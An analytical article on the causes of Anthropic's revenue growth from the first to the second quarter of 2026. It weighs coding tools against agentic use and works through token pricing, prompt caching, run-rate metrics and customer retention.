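# Why Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026: coding tools, agents and other explanations

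## The reported quarter and how Anthropic charges for Claude

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company founded in 2021 by former executives and researchers of OpenAI, now its chief rival. It makes Claude, a family of language models, which are programs that read and write text and can also operate other software. Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023 and had revenue of $41 million that year. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. It was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and $11.555 billion in the second quarter. These figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists them by year and quarter.

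Why revenue more than doubled between two neighbouring quarters is a matter of dispute, and the dispute began before the second quarter was over.

### The May projection and who explained it

By Wednesday 20 May 2026, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter ending in June, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter. The Journal had reviewed financial projections that Anthropic gave investors during a funding round, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges*. In CNBC's *Anthropic set to hit $10.9 billion in revenue during second quarter*, an unnamed source confirmed both revenue figures. Quartz (2026) noted that a person familiar with the matter also told Reuters that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million. The actual profit was $974 million. *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches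 Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses* (Curry, 2026) cited the Financial Times for the same projection. All four news organisations were very likely reporting the same set of numbers.

The explanations varied more than the figures did. The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* gave the fullest one. It said the "main driver is Anthropic's coding tools", which companies had adopted in large numbers since January, and also cited "agentic" use, in which the model works on its own for longer periods. PYMNTS called demand for the coding tools the "primary growth driver" and mentioned agents only in noting Claude's ability to handle "agentic commerce", a much narrower use. Quartz more cautiously described growth as "driven in part by demand for Claude Code", the company's coding agent, and added a rise in consumer use. Curry wrote that businesses were choosing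 Claude for research and customer operations as well as for code. CNBC named no cause for the quarter but repeated an April statement in which Anthropic attributed the strain on its systems to enterprise and developer demand and a "sharp rise" in consumer usage.

These outlets attributed the numbers to the investor projections, or to people familiar with them, but gave the cause in their own voice. The Decoder lists the Journal as the source for its whole article, so the emphasis on coding may have come from the Journal's reporters. That would still make it a journalist's interpretation of the business. No outlet reported a breakdown of the $10.9 billion by product or by kind of work.

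Anthropic's own statements were less specific. When it announced a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, Anthropic (2026) attributed its growth to its position with enterprises and developers, though it gave Claude Code more space than any other product. When it announced the next round on 28 May, Anthropic (2026) described growing adoption among enterprise customers worldwide and did not rank its products.

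On 15 August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, on documents that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors ahead of its share sale. The documents gave preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion and first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion. The S-1 put second-quarter revenue at $11.555 billion, which is $655 million, or 6%, above the May projection. The first-quarter figure hardly changed. The 130% growth that reporters quoted in May fits first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion better than $4.8 billion, which would give 127%, so the projections may already have used the lower number. Actual growth was 144%. Those who explained the growth in May did so with six weeks of the quarter left, and were explaining a smaller rise than the one that took place.

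### What Anthropic sells

Customers can buy Claude in several forms, and much of the debate over the revenue growth is about which ones they were paying for. Rijo (2026) quotes the S-1's definitions in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The Claude Platform is the programming interface and tools that other companies use to build their own products on Claude, such as a retailer's customer service bot. Claude Code is "our coding agent", which plans, writes, tests and debugs code across large code bases. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public that May. Claude Cowork, a research preview since January 2026, is the equivalent for office work. It reads files, moves between applications and carries out long sequences of steps without showing the user the underlying code. Claude.ai is the chat application, which Anthropic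 began to merge with Cowork in September 2026, after the second quarter.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next, whereas a chat assistant answers a question and stops. When an engineer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, for example, the model may open a dozen files, change two of them, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

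"Coding tools" and "agentic use" therefore overlap, because coding is a kind of work, agentic use is a way of working, and Claude Code involves both. A reader who took The Decoder's "on top of that" literally would count Claude Code's revenue twice. The categories also do not match the products. Some coding happens outside Claude Code, when another firm builds a programming assistant on the Claude Platform, and Cowork is an agent mainly for work other than coding. Evans (2026), a technology analyst writing shortly after the May reports, avoided the problem by treating "agentic coding" as a single category, and thought it was the source of nearly all the new demand.

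### The meter and the subscription

Anthropic earns its revenue from metered use and from subscriptions. Metered customers pay by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. AI companies quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for what the model reads and a higher one for what it writes. For example, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.5 in May was $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those rates, a chat reply that takes 1,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing costs two cents, while an agent's job that takes two million tokens of reading and 100,000 of writing costs $13. Agents easily reach such totals because the model generally has to reread the record of earlier steps at each new step. Suppliers often discount repeated text, which reduces the cost of this rereading.

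Subscribers, who are individuals on Pro or Max plans or businesses paying for seats, instead pay a fixed fee per period to use Claude up to a limit. They pay nothing extra if they double their use within that limit. A surge in use therefore raises consumption revenue at once, but raises subscription revenue only when people buy a plan or move to a more expensive one. In an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said he expected subscriptions to disappear eventually, since Anthropic had already shifted towards charging for use.

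### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Most of the figures that Anthropic published before the S-1 were for run-rate revenue, and it is easy to mistake these for income. Recognised revenue is what a company books under accounting rules for service it delivered in a period. Run-rate revenue takes a recent short period and scales it up to a year. Willison (2026) quotes the formula that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews obtained from "a person familiar with the matter":

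run-rate revenue = 13 × (consumption sales of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the scaling is reasonable, but it treats one month as typical. In a separate post, Willison (2026) cited an anonymous claim in Axios that a company had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to cap its employees' use of Claude. If true, this temporarily added about $6 billion to the run-rate but only $0.5 billion to actual revenue. Evans adds that Anthropic states its run-rate before subtracting payments to the partners that run its models, whereas OpenAI subtracts such payments first, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

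Run-rate and recognised revenue differ widely in a company growing this fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of about $9 billion, but its recognised revenue for that year was $4.585 billion, roughly half as much. Curry compared the $10.9 billion of revenue projected for one quarter with that $9 billion, which is an annual rate. The $9 billion figure comes from an announcement of 6 April in which Anthropic (2026) said that the rate had since passed $30 billion. The other run-rates in the series come from the February and May funding announcements. Dividing each rate by four makes it comparable with a quarter's revenue.

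| Date | Run-rate revenue | One quarter at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | $7.5 billion |
| May 2026 (announced on 28 May) | over $47 billion | $11.8 billion |

The S-1 supports the reported run-rates. Four quarters at $11.555 billion would make about $46 billion a year. A steadily rising run-rate should be close to its quarterly average near the middle of the quarter, and Anthropic's crossed $47 billion in May. CNBC's source also put revenue for 2026 so far at $10 billion. If that total ran to 20 May, revenue was about $5.3 billion in the first seven weeks of the quarter and $6.3 billion in the last six, so sales were still accelerating when the reports appeared. The run-rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run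 rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. Recognised revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, by about 45% according to the early figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The series implies that roughly $2.8 billion of the $6.8 billion increase came from growth that had already happened by the first week of April. If sales had stayed at April's annual rate of $30 billion until the end of June, the quarter would still have brought in $7.5 billion, 59% more than the first. The earlier growth showed up in the second quarter because that was the first full quarter to contain it. A cause that began only in May can therefore explain only part of the rise, and the more promising candidates were already having an effect in February and March.

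### Four factors

An identity helps to keep the rival explanations apart:

revenue = customers × tasks per customer × tokens per task × price per token

Here "price per token" means total revenue, including subscription fees, divided by all the tokens that customers used. When the factors are written as ratios, customers, tasks and tokens cancel and only revenue remains, so the equation holds whatever happened in the quarter. It doesn't show what caused revenue to grow, but it is useful because anyone who proposes a cause has to say which factor it changed and by how much.

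The product of the four factors was 2.44 times as large in the second quarter as in the first. If all four had grown equally, each would have risen by 25%. Because the factors multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the extra $6.8 billion among them in dollars. But their logarithms add up, so each factor's share of the growth can be measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives "main driver" a definite meaning. For example, a factor that doubled while the other three together rose by 22% would account for 78% of the growth on that scale.

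The coding explanation in The Decoder is mostly about the number of customers, since it reported that companies adopted the tools en masse. It can also be about tasks per customer, if firms that already had Claude Code gave it more of their programming. Curry's broader account of business adoption and Quartz's remark about consumers also depend on the number of customers. The agent explanation is about tokens per task and, to some extent, tasks per customer, since people give agents jobs they would never have typed into a chat window. Rolfes described several of these changes at once, with more customers deploying more agents to complete more steps, and more tokens going into each task.

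The May headlines left out one factor, price. It changes when Anthropic changes its list prices, when customers switch to a more expensive or cheaper model, and when they move from a flat fee to paying by usage. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model had the same price per token as its predecessor but a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which split the same text into more of them. In the identity, this counts as more tokens per task, although it was a price rise for the customer.

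Computing capacity, which the equation omits, limits the first three factors taken together, because Anthropic can sell only as many tokens as its hardware can process. Demand exceeded capacity at times that spring, and the company slowed some users' access. During such a shortage, use by new customers may partly displace use by existing ones, and new hardware can raise revenue even if demand stays the same.

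The factors also don't vary independently. If a subscriber runs twice as many tasks for the same fee, one factor doubles, another halves, and Anthropic's revenue doesn't change. A million new users who each ask a few questions would raise the customer count and lower the average number of tasks per customer, even if existing customers didn't change how they used Claude. The counts that companies publish also seldom isolate one factor. Anthropic announced in April that more than 1,000 business customers were spending over $1 million a year at their current rate, up from more than 500 in February. A firm could join that group by starting to use Claude, giving it more work, moving the same work to agents, or paying more per token.

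## The case that coding tools drove the growth

The coding explanation is that businesses spent these sums mainly because their engineering departments adopted Claude Code and then gave it more and more of their programming. The Decoder and PYMNTS took this view in May. After the results reached investors, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that "Claude Code is the biggest catalyst" for Anthropic's growth.

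Claude Code's revenue was already rising steeply in February, so it could have contributed to growth that began before the second quarter. Companies had started to buy it for whole departments, and programming is better suited to paid agents than most office work is. According to the S-1, one group of heavy Claude Code users spends about 20 times as much as the average office user who doesn't code.

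### From research preview to $2.5 billion

Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code in February 2025, slightly ahead of its main rival, OpenAI. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, OpenAI released Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in the command line, in April and a cloud version in May.

Claude Code had an annual revenue run-rate of $500 million by September 2025, according to the AI news site gentic.news. The investment site Inter Capital reports that it passed $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. This fivefold rise in five months is an average of 38% a month, and it took monthly revenue from about $42 million to a little over $200 million.

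When Anthropic announced its February funding round, it said business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of the year and enterprises now supplied over half of the product's revenue. A quadrupling in six weeks may have started from a small base, and one subscription might cover a handful of engineers or several thousand. But the move from individual to company buyers could help explain the timing of the growth. An engineer who pays for a personal plan can start using it the same day, while a company has to hand out accounts, connect the tool to its code and let people learn which jobs to give it, so its use may keep rising for months after the sale. A firm that signed up in February would have paid for only part of the first quarter but all of the second, and probably at a higher level of use.

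Rolfes told Morningstar that Claude Code and enterprise customers "together generate more than half of Anthropic's revenue". This is easy to confuse with Anthropic's statement about revenue from Claude Code alone. Enterprise customers buy Claude for many purposes besides programming, so the combined share doesn't measure revenue from coding.

In *Anthropic*, a June note to investors, Rolfes (2026) called Claude Code the company's moat, meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Customers had built it into the automated systems they use to test and release software, so Rolfes thought that a rival with a better model would struggle to displace it. Rolfes also cited a lead in model quality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Rolfes expected such leads to last only six to twelve months.

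The note also gives Claude Code 54% of enterprise coding, although a later page gives the same 54% to Claude as a whole, which would include programming assistants that other firms build on Anthropic's models. Either way, the figure is a share of the market, not of Anthropic's revenue. Rolfes evidently thought the revenue share was large, warning that Anthropic could suffer if enterprise coding stopped growing. But the note still uses February's revenue figure of $2.5 billion for Claude Code, although Anthropic's total run-rate had since risen from $14 billion to $47 billion.

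### Why programming suits a paid agent

A customer who pays by the token pays for an agent's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. Agents are therefore most worth buying where failures are easy to detect. Programmers are unusually well equipped to detect them because they write tests, small programs that check whether the main program gives the expected result. If a test fails, the error message often points to the faulty line, and Claude Code can correct it without waiting for a person.

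No one can run a test like that on a legal memo, so a lawyer has to read it, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, so developers still have to review the code, but they can at least start from code that runs.

Programming is also already digital. The code, the record of past changes and the bug reports are mostly text on machines that an agent can reach. An agent that handles insurance claims might have to deal with scanned forms, telephone calls and an old database that no outside program can open. Someone has to connect the agent to all of these before it can do much paid work.

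The high cost of developers' time also makes a large Claude bill easier to justify. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, including overheads, and works 2,000 hours, each hour costs $100. A Claude bill of $1,500 a month then pays for itself if the agent saves 15 hours a month, or about 45 minutes per working day. For an employee who costs a quarter as much, the agent would have to save 60 hours a month to justify the same bill.

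People were giving Claude larger pieces of work before 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a study of how people use Claude, reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. The share that involved creating programs rose by 4.5 percentage points, while the share that involved debugging fell by 2.9 points. The study did not measure revenue, but these changes are consistent with the coding explanation.

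Companies may also want more software when it becomes cheaper to produce. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, contrasts programming with processing insurance claims or reviewing contracts, where working faster may just reduce the amount of work left. An insurer doesn't receive more claims because it settles them sooner, but most companies have a long list of programs and repairs that they would commission at a lower price. If Lorica is right, an engineering department could still have plenty to do after an agent doubles its programmers' productivity, and Anthropic could keep selling it tokens.

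Chat assistants have been harder to turn into revenue. OpenAI said in February that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers. Willison cites these figures in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* and argues that coding and general-purpose agents finally gave the two companies something customers would pay heavily for. Because the argument also covers general-purpose agents such as Claude Cowork, it supports agents in general as much as coding.

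Developers may have brought in other customers too. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that, according to the S-1, Claude has spread largely because software developers and other professionals used it themselves and then pushed for it at work. Anthropic considers developers especially important because they understand how systems work and colleagues trust their judgement of technical tools. An engineer's enthusiasm could lead a finance department to buy Claude, in which case coding would have helped cause spending that isn't counted as coding revenue. The May reports that call coding a "driver" of growth don't distinguish this indirect effect from spending on coding itself, and the evidence for the indirect effect is mostly Anthropic's own description of how it grew.

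### What coders and other office workers spend

The S-1 compares spending by users of Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. According to 华尔街见闻, those who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or less than $1,500 a month. Rijo also reports the under-$75 figure.

Some accounts say "customers" instead of "users", which changes the meaning because Anthropic counts a whole organisation as one customer. 华尔街见闻 and Rijo both say "users", and they must be right given Claude Enterprise's prices. The self-service version costs at least $20 per seat per month, according to Sacra, with a minimum of 20 seats and a further charge for use. Even the smallest organisation would pay $400 a month before usage charges, so an average below $75 has to be per person. After the $20 seat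 fee, the average non-coder's metered use comes to less than $55 a month.

The comparison sets the average of one group against the top of another. That is easy to miss, and the summary at the head of the 华尔街见闻 article leaves out the 5% and has enterprise users of Claude Code in general spending 20 times as much as ordinary users. This would be a far stronger finding. To see how much stronger, take 100 users of Claude Code and measure their spending in multiples of the non-coder's average. The top five spend 20 each, which makes 100 in total. What the whole group spends on average depends on the other 95:

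| Spending by each of the other 95 | Average for all 100 coders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 5.75 |

The first row is a theoretical minimum, because everyone pays for at least a seat. The second row is quite possible, and in it the average coder spends only about twice as much as the average non-coder, even though the top 5% of coders account for half of all coders' spending. There must be heavy users among the non-coders too, such as a financial analyst who has Cowork build spreadsheets all day. Comparing the top 5% of each group would be a fairer test of whether coding leads to unusually high spending.

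The comparison also leaves out individual subscribers and the companies that build products on the Claude Platform. But it shows that some programmers use Claude so much that the bill would be very high for a chat assistant, and that their employers were willing to pay it.

### From large bills to faster growth

High spending is not the same as growth in spending. An engineer who ran up a bill of $1,500 a month in March and the same bill in June would have added nothing to the increase between the two quarters. Coding's contribution to that increase can be written as

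contribution = (coders in Q2 × average spending in Q2) − (coders in Q1 × average spending in Q1)

Coding supplied most of the $6.8 billion increase only if it added more than $3.4 billion. The S-1's comparison gives a rough figure for how much the heaviest coders on one plan spent in the quarter after the increase, but it doesn't give the number of coders in any quarter.

Claude Code's run-rate gives a rough check on how much the product contributed to Anthropic's growth. It rose by about $1.5 billion between November and February. Anthropic's total run-rate rose by $5 billion in the last six weeks of that period alone, so Claude Code accounted for at most about 30% of the company's growth over those months. The total rose by another $33 billion by May. To supply half of that increase, Claude Code's run-rate would have had to grow from $2.5 billion to about $19 billion in little more than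 three months. At its earlier pace of 38% a month, it would have reached only about $7 billion.

Claude Code's growth may have accelerated, as the whole company's did. Revenue from other firms' programming assistants that run on Claude also counts toward coding's share of the total. But Claude Code alone could explain the quarter only if it grew far faster after February than before, and the February figures don't cover those later months.

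Claude Code's revenue is also an imperfect measure of coding because people use the product for other work. Rijo quotes the S-1's example of NASA engineers who used it to plan a drive by the Mars rover Perseverance, and Sacra notes that people use it for documentation and analysis. In addition, a single subscription fee can cover both chat and Claude Code, so the revenue credited to Claude Code depends on how Anthropic divides the fee.

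Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, was probably too new to explain much of the growth. It was only about five months old at the end of June. When Claude Code was that age, in July 2025, it had probably not yet reached a run-rate of $500 million. Rijo quotes the S-1 as saying that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point", but even if Cowork earned several times as much as Claude Code had, it would have supplied only a small part of the quarter's $11.555 billion in revenue.

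It is also unclear whether Claude Code causes people to spend more or attracts those who would have spent heavily anyway. A team with millions of lines of old code to rewrite needs a lot of AI whichever product it chooses. If it was already buying the same tokens through the Claude Platform, switching to Claude Code would make the coding product look more important without adding to Anthropic's revenue. The same may be true of developers in general, whom Lorica describes as unusually enthusiastic adopters of AI. Lorica also recalls a saying among venture investors that a company's first customers often don't represent the wider market.

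One way to separate the two possibilities is to look at how spending changed when a company gave Claude Code to everyone. Uber is the nearest published example. According to a blog post by the training company Enterprise DNA, Uber gave the tool to its 5,000 engineers in December 2025. By April, 84% of them were using it at least once a month, AI was generating 70% of the code they committed, and Uber had spent its entire AI budget for the year. Since the engineers worked for Uber before and after the rollout, an influx of customers who already had large needs can't explain the spending. This is better evidence than the S-1 comparison that Claude Code itself raises spending.

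Uber's case is less useful as evidence about the second quarter. The post doesn't say how large the budget was or whether all of it went to Anthropic, and much of the spending must have come in the first quarter, which is the baseline for the growth. Uber would have added to that growth only if it spent even more in the second quarter. That is uncertain, because Rolfes told Morningstar that the company's reaction to the bill was "That's way too much."

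## The case that agents raised spending per customer

A bill like Uber's depends on how many people use Claude and how much work each of them gives it. According to the agent explanation, which is mostly about the amount of work, Anthropic's existing customers moved from asking Claude questions to handing it whole tasks, in programming and in other office work, and each task used far more tokens than a chat. Sacra writes that an agent makes many calls to the model during one job, so spending can grow with the number, length and complexity of jobs "without requiring an equivalent increase in users".

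This explanation overlaps with the coding one, since Claude Code is an agent. If coding drove the growth, though, most of it should have come from engineering departments. If the cause was delegation to agents, bills should have risen faster than the number of users wherever people used agents, including in accounts departments.

### Inside an agent's loop

Suppose an accountant asks Cowork to compare 30 supplier invoices with a payments ledger and list the discrepancies. The software around the model first sends it standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the accountant's request. The model processes this input and outputs a short request for a tool, such as the one that opens the ledger. The software opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the input and calls the model again. The model's next output is a request for the first invoice, and the cycle continues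 until the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool request.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to send the whole record each time. By the thirtieth invoice, the model is processing the first 29 again. Chat software also sends the earlier messages with each new one, but a person may type only a few messages, while an agent can make dozens of calls without human input.

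If the first call reads C tokens and each step adds a tokens to the record, then n calls read

total tokens read = nC + a × n(n − 1)/2

The last term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the record starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 at each step, an agent reads 2.96 million tokens over 60 calls, although the record is only about 94,000 tokens long at the final call. Over 120 calls, it reads 11.3 million tokens, nearly four times as many, but writes only twice as many. If the model writes 800 of the 1,500 tokens added at each step, its output over 60 calls is 48,000 tokens, less than 2% of the total.

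In practice, agents have to limit this growth by summarising or discarding old parts of the record, because every model has a maximum input length. Some office work uses more input than programming. A model that operates an application through its windows and menus usually works from screenshots, and each one counts as input tokens.

Longer assignments are central to Anthropic's plans. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company wants Claude to handle work that takes weeks, with millions of copies eventually running at once. This is a goal for later years, but it explains why investors care about how long tasks run as well as how many users there are.

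### Prompt caching and the cost of a task

Suppliers can discount repeated text because of a technique called prompt caching. When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The supplier can store these values and reuse them if the next call begins with the same text.

The stored values can be reused only if the text matches from the beginning. Changing one word near the start makes them useless for everything after that word, so agent software adds new material at the end. Suppliers also keep the values for only a limited time, so if an agent waits too long for someone's approval, the customer may have to pay full price for the whole record when the agent resumes.

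As an illustration, take prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, with 90% off for cached input. A chat that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 1.35 cents. Now take an agent that makes 60 calls, each of which reads 50,000 tokens, 90% of them cached, and writes 800. One of those calls costs 4.05 cents:

| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
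| Cached input | 45,000 | $0.30 | 1.35 cents |
| New input | 5,000 | $3.00 | 1.50 cents |
| Output | 800 | $15.00 | 1.20 cents |

The whole task costs $2.43, 180 times as much as the chat. Rereading the cached text in a single call costs as much as the entire chat, even though cached text is billed at a tenth of the normal price. Input makes up 98% of the agent's tokens and 70% of the task's cost. Without caching, the task would cost $9.72.

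This calculation leaves out the surcharge for writing text to the cache. A 25% surcharge on the new input would add less than 25 cents to the task. The multiple of 180 doesn't depend on the exact token prices. On the three models whose November prices Sacra lists, output costs five times as much as input, as in the example, so with the same cache discount the task would still cost 180 times as much as the chat. It would cost $1.62 on Sonnet 5.5, $3.24 on Opus 5.5 and $8.10 on Fable 5.1.

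The multiple depends far more on the size of the task. A job of ten calls, each reading 20,000 tokens with the same share cached and writing 800, would cost 23 cents, or about 17 times as much as the chat. A customer can also set many agents to work on one assignment. Sacra cites a project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological data. The project was Anthropic's own research and not a sale, but it used as many tokens as 84,000 of the example chats.

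Token counts overstate how much agents contribute to revenue. The 60-call task uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as the chat but costs only 180 times as much, because the average price falls from $5.40 per million tokens to about 80 cents. In the four-factor identity, a shift to agents therefore greatly raises tokens per task and lowers the price per token, even if Anthropic doesn't change its list prices.

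Running time adds little to the bill. Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service that runs customers' agents for them, costs eight cents per hour of active work, plus the charge for tokens. If the 60-call task took an hour, the hourly fee would add about 3% to its cost.

### How much delegation the growth required

When one agent task costs as much as 180 chats, a small change in what customers ask for can multiply their bills. The next table applies the example's costs to a customer who uses an agent for some requests and chat for the rest.

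| Share of requests given to an agent | Average cost per request | Agents' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 cents | 65% |
| 3.25% | 9.2 cents | 86% |
| 10% | 25.5 cents | 95% |

Raising agents' share of requests from 1% to 3.25% multiplies spending by 2.44, the same factor by which Anthropic's revenue grew between the two quarters. This requires no new customers and no more requests, and nearly 97% of requests are still chats. A shift to agents could therefore explain the quarter's growth.

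Most of the extra use would also have brought in revenue right away, because usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Franzen.

The same arithmetic complicates the agent explanation, because agents account for 65% of spending even at 1% of requests. Claude Code had been on sale for most of a year by April, so agents had probably overtaken chats as a source of metered revenue well before then. If so, the growth couldn't have come just from customers discovering agents. Customers would have had to run more than three times as many agent tasks as in the first quarter, or much longer ones, and some of those tasks may have come from new customers.

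The cost of each task also doesn't have to keep rising. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic in the S-1, Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. That model came too late to affect the second quarter, but it shows why better models don't necessarily raise spending per customer. A better model may finish the same job in fewer steps, so customers would spend less unless they gave it more work.

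Spending on Claude Enterprise gives some indirect evidence that people outside programming delegate work to agents. The average non-coder's metered use came to less than $55 a month. At the prices in the example, $55 buys about 4,000 short chats or 22 agent tasks. Few office workers have 4,000 chats a month, or about 190 per working day, but 22 tasks is only about one a day. If the true average was close to $55, agents probably accounted for a good deal of non-coders' spending. But the average may have been well below that, and chats about long documents cost more than the short ones in the example. The figure is also for the third quarter rather than the second.

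### Existing customers and the 900% figure

The best evidence that existing customers spent more is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier:

net revenue retention = (the group's revenue now ÷ the same group's revenue a year ago) × 100%

The measure counts customers who have left as zero and excludes those who have joined since. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's figure was about 900%. Existing customers were paying nine times as much as a year before, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net.

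Total revenue had grown only a little faster. The amended S-1 added third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.956 billion, which *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) rounds to $17 billion. Revenue was $2.545 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, and $1.16 billion in the first six months, according to Franzen. That leaves about $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so third-quarter revenue was about 12.3 times as high in 2026.

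If the retention figure covers all customers, those already paying in the third quarter of 2025 increased their quarterly spending about ninefold in a year, from $1.38 billion to $12.4 billion. That would be 73% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with the other $4.5 billion coming from customers who joined during the year. On the logarithmic scale, the ninefold rise would account for 88% of the annual growth.

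Lorica and Sacra both cite the 900%, but neither gives Anthropic's definition of the measure. Some companies compare single quarters and others whole years, though the choice makes little difference here. Anthropic's revenue was about $35.3 billion in the year to September 2026 and between $2.5 billion and $2.9 billion in the year before, depending on how much of 2024's $386 million came in the last quarter of 2024. With these annual figures, existing customers' share would be between 65% and 75%.

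Which customers Anthropic includes in the measure matters much more. Some companies leave out consumers or small accounts. Suppose the measure covers only business customers, and that they supplied 70% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, their spending would have grown to $8.7 billion, or 51% of the total. Existing consumers would add something to that, but we couldn't work out how much from the 900% figure.

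Even so, the figure was a surprise. In early June, PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170% until the S-1 gave better data, and still rated the quality of its revenue above that of the other leading AI companies it scored. Second-quarter revenue was 14.7 times the $787 million that Morningstar gives for a year earlier. At 140% retention, existing customers from the previous year would have supplied only $1.1 billion of the $11.555 billion, and nearly all of the growth would have come from new customers. At 900%, existing customers would have supplied $7.1 billion, or 61%. The true rate for June may have been different, but Anthropic probably didn't grow almost entirely by signing up new customers.

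An annual measure may understate how much of the second quarter's rise came from existing customers. A company that first bought Claude in December 2025 counts as new in a comparison with September 2025. But it was already a customer in the first quarter of 2026, so any increase in its spending from the first quarter to the second came from an existing customer.

None of this shows that customers gave Claude longer tasks. A whole organisation counts as one customer, so a bank that extends Claude from 50 employees to 450 can reach 900% retention even if the new users work just as the first 50 did. Uber's rollout of Claude Code would have raised its spending in the same way. In the identity, retention combines tasks per customer, tokens per task and price per token, and it can't separate wider use within a company from heavier use by each person.

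Lorica interprets the 900% as customers "expanding from small starting points". Many companies were still running trials in the autumn of 2025, and a successful trial can lead to a purchase nine times as large. Customers may also differ widely, because the average gives the most weight to the largest bills. If 100 customers each spent $10,000 last year, and one of them now spends $8.01 million while the other 99 haven't changed, retention for the group is 900%. The figure could therefore reflect a general shift to agents or a few very large accounts.

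### Joint use and Cowork's early adoption

According to the S-1, more than half of the customers who spend over $100,000 a year now use both the Claude Platform and one of Anthropic's own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Lorica also sees customers moving beyond the programming interface to Claude Code and Cowork. A retailer that built a customer service bot on the platform might later give its engineers Claude Code and its purchasing staff Cowork. That would raise spending per customer, and agents would do much of the additional work, because Anthropic's newer applications are agents.

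The rise is weaker evidence of expansion than it looks, because many companies crossed the $100,000 line in between and the two figures therefore cover different groups of customers. Suppose there were 4,000 such customers at the end of 2025, of whom 1,200, or 30%, used both products, and 12,000 by September. If 60% of the 8,000 newcomers used both, the overall share would reach 50% even if none of the original 4,000 had added a product.

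Joint use doesn't measure delegation either. A customer can qualify as a joint user by using the platform and Claude.ai, the chat application, while many customers run agents on the platform alone. A company that moved its engineers from an in-house agent to Claude Code would become a joint user without delegating any more work.

Cowork is a better test of whether delegation spread beyond programming. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes Anthropic's growth since the start of 2025 to Claude Code and Cowork together, although Cowork didn't exist for the first year of that period. Anthropic's claim in the S-1 that Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same age is more useful. But Anthropic's revenue was $376 million in the quarter when Claude Code appeared, in February 2025, and more than 12 times that in the quarter when Cowork appeared. Anthropic had many more customers to offer Cowork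 to, so its adoption could have outpaced Claude Code's even if a smaller proportion of them tried it.

"Adoption" may also refer to users rather than spending. Someone who tries Cowork once to tidy a folder counts as an adopter but brings in very little money. Lorica considers Cowork an important test of whether agents will take on longer and more complex work across a company. Its early adoption shows that many people wanted to try an office agent, but not that they gave it enough work to affect revenue by June.

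### The missing split between agents and chats

Anthropic has not published how much of its second-quarter revenue or token use came from agents and how much from conversation. Its product categories don't separate the two clearly either, because the Claude Platform serves simple chatbots as well as agents that run for hours, and a subscriber may use chat and Cowork under the same plan. The merger of Cowork with Claude.ai has made the two even harder to separate, because users can now go from a question to a long task "in the same conversation" (S-1, quoted by Rijo).

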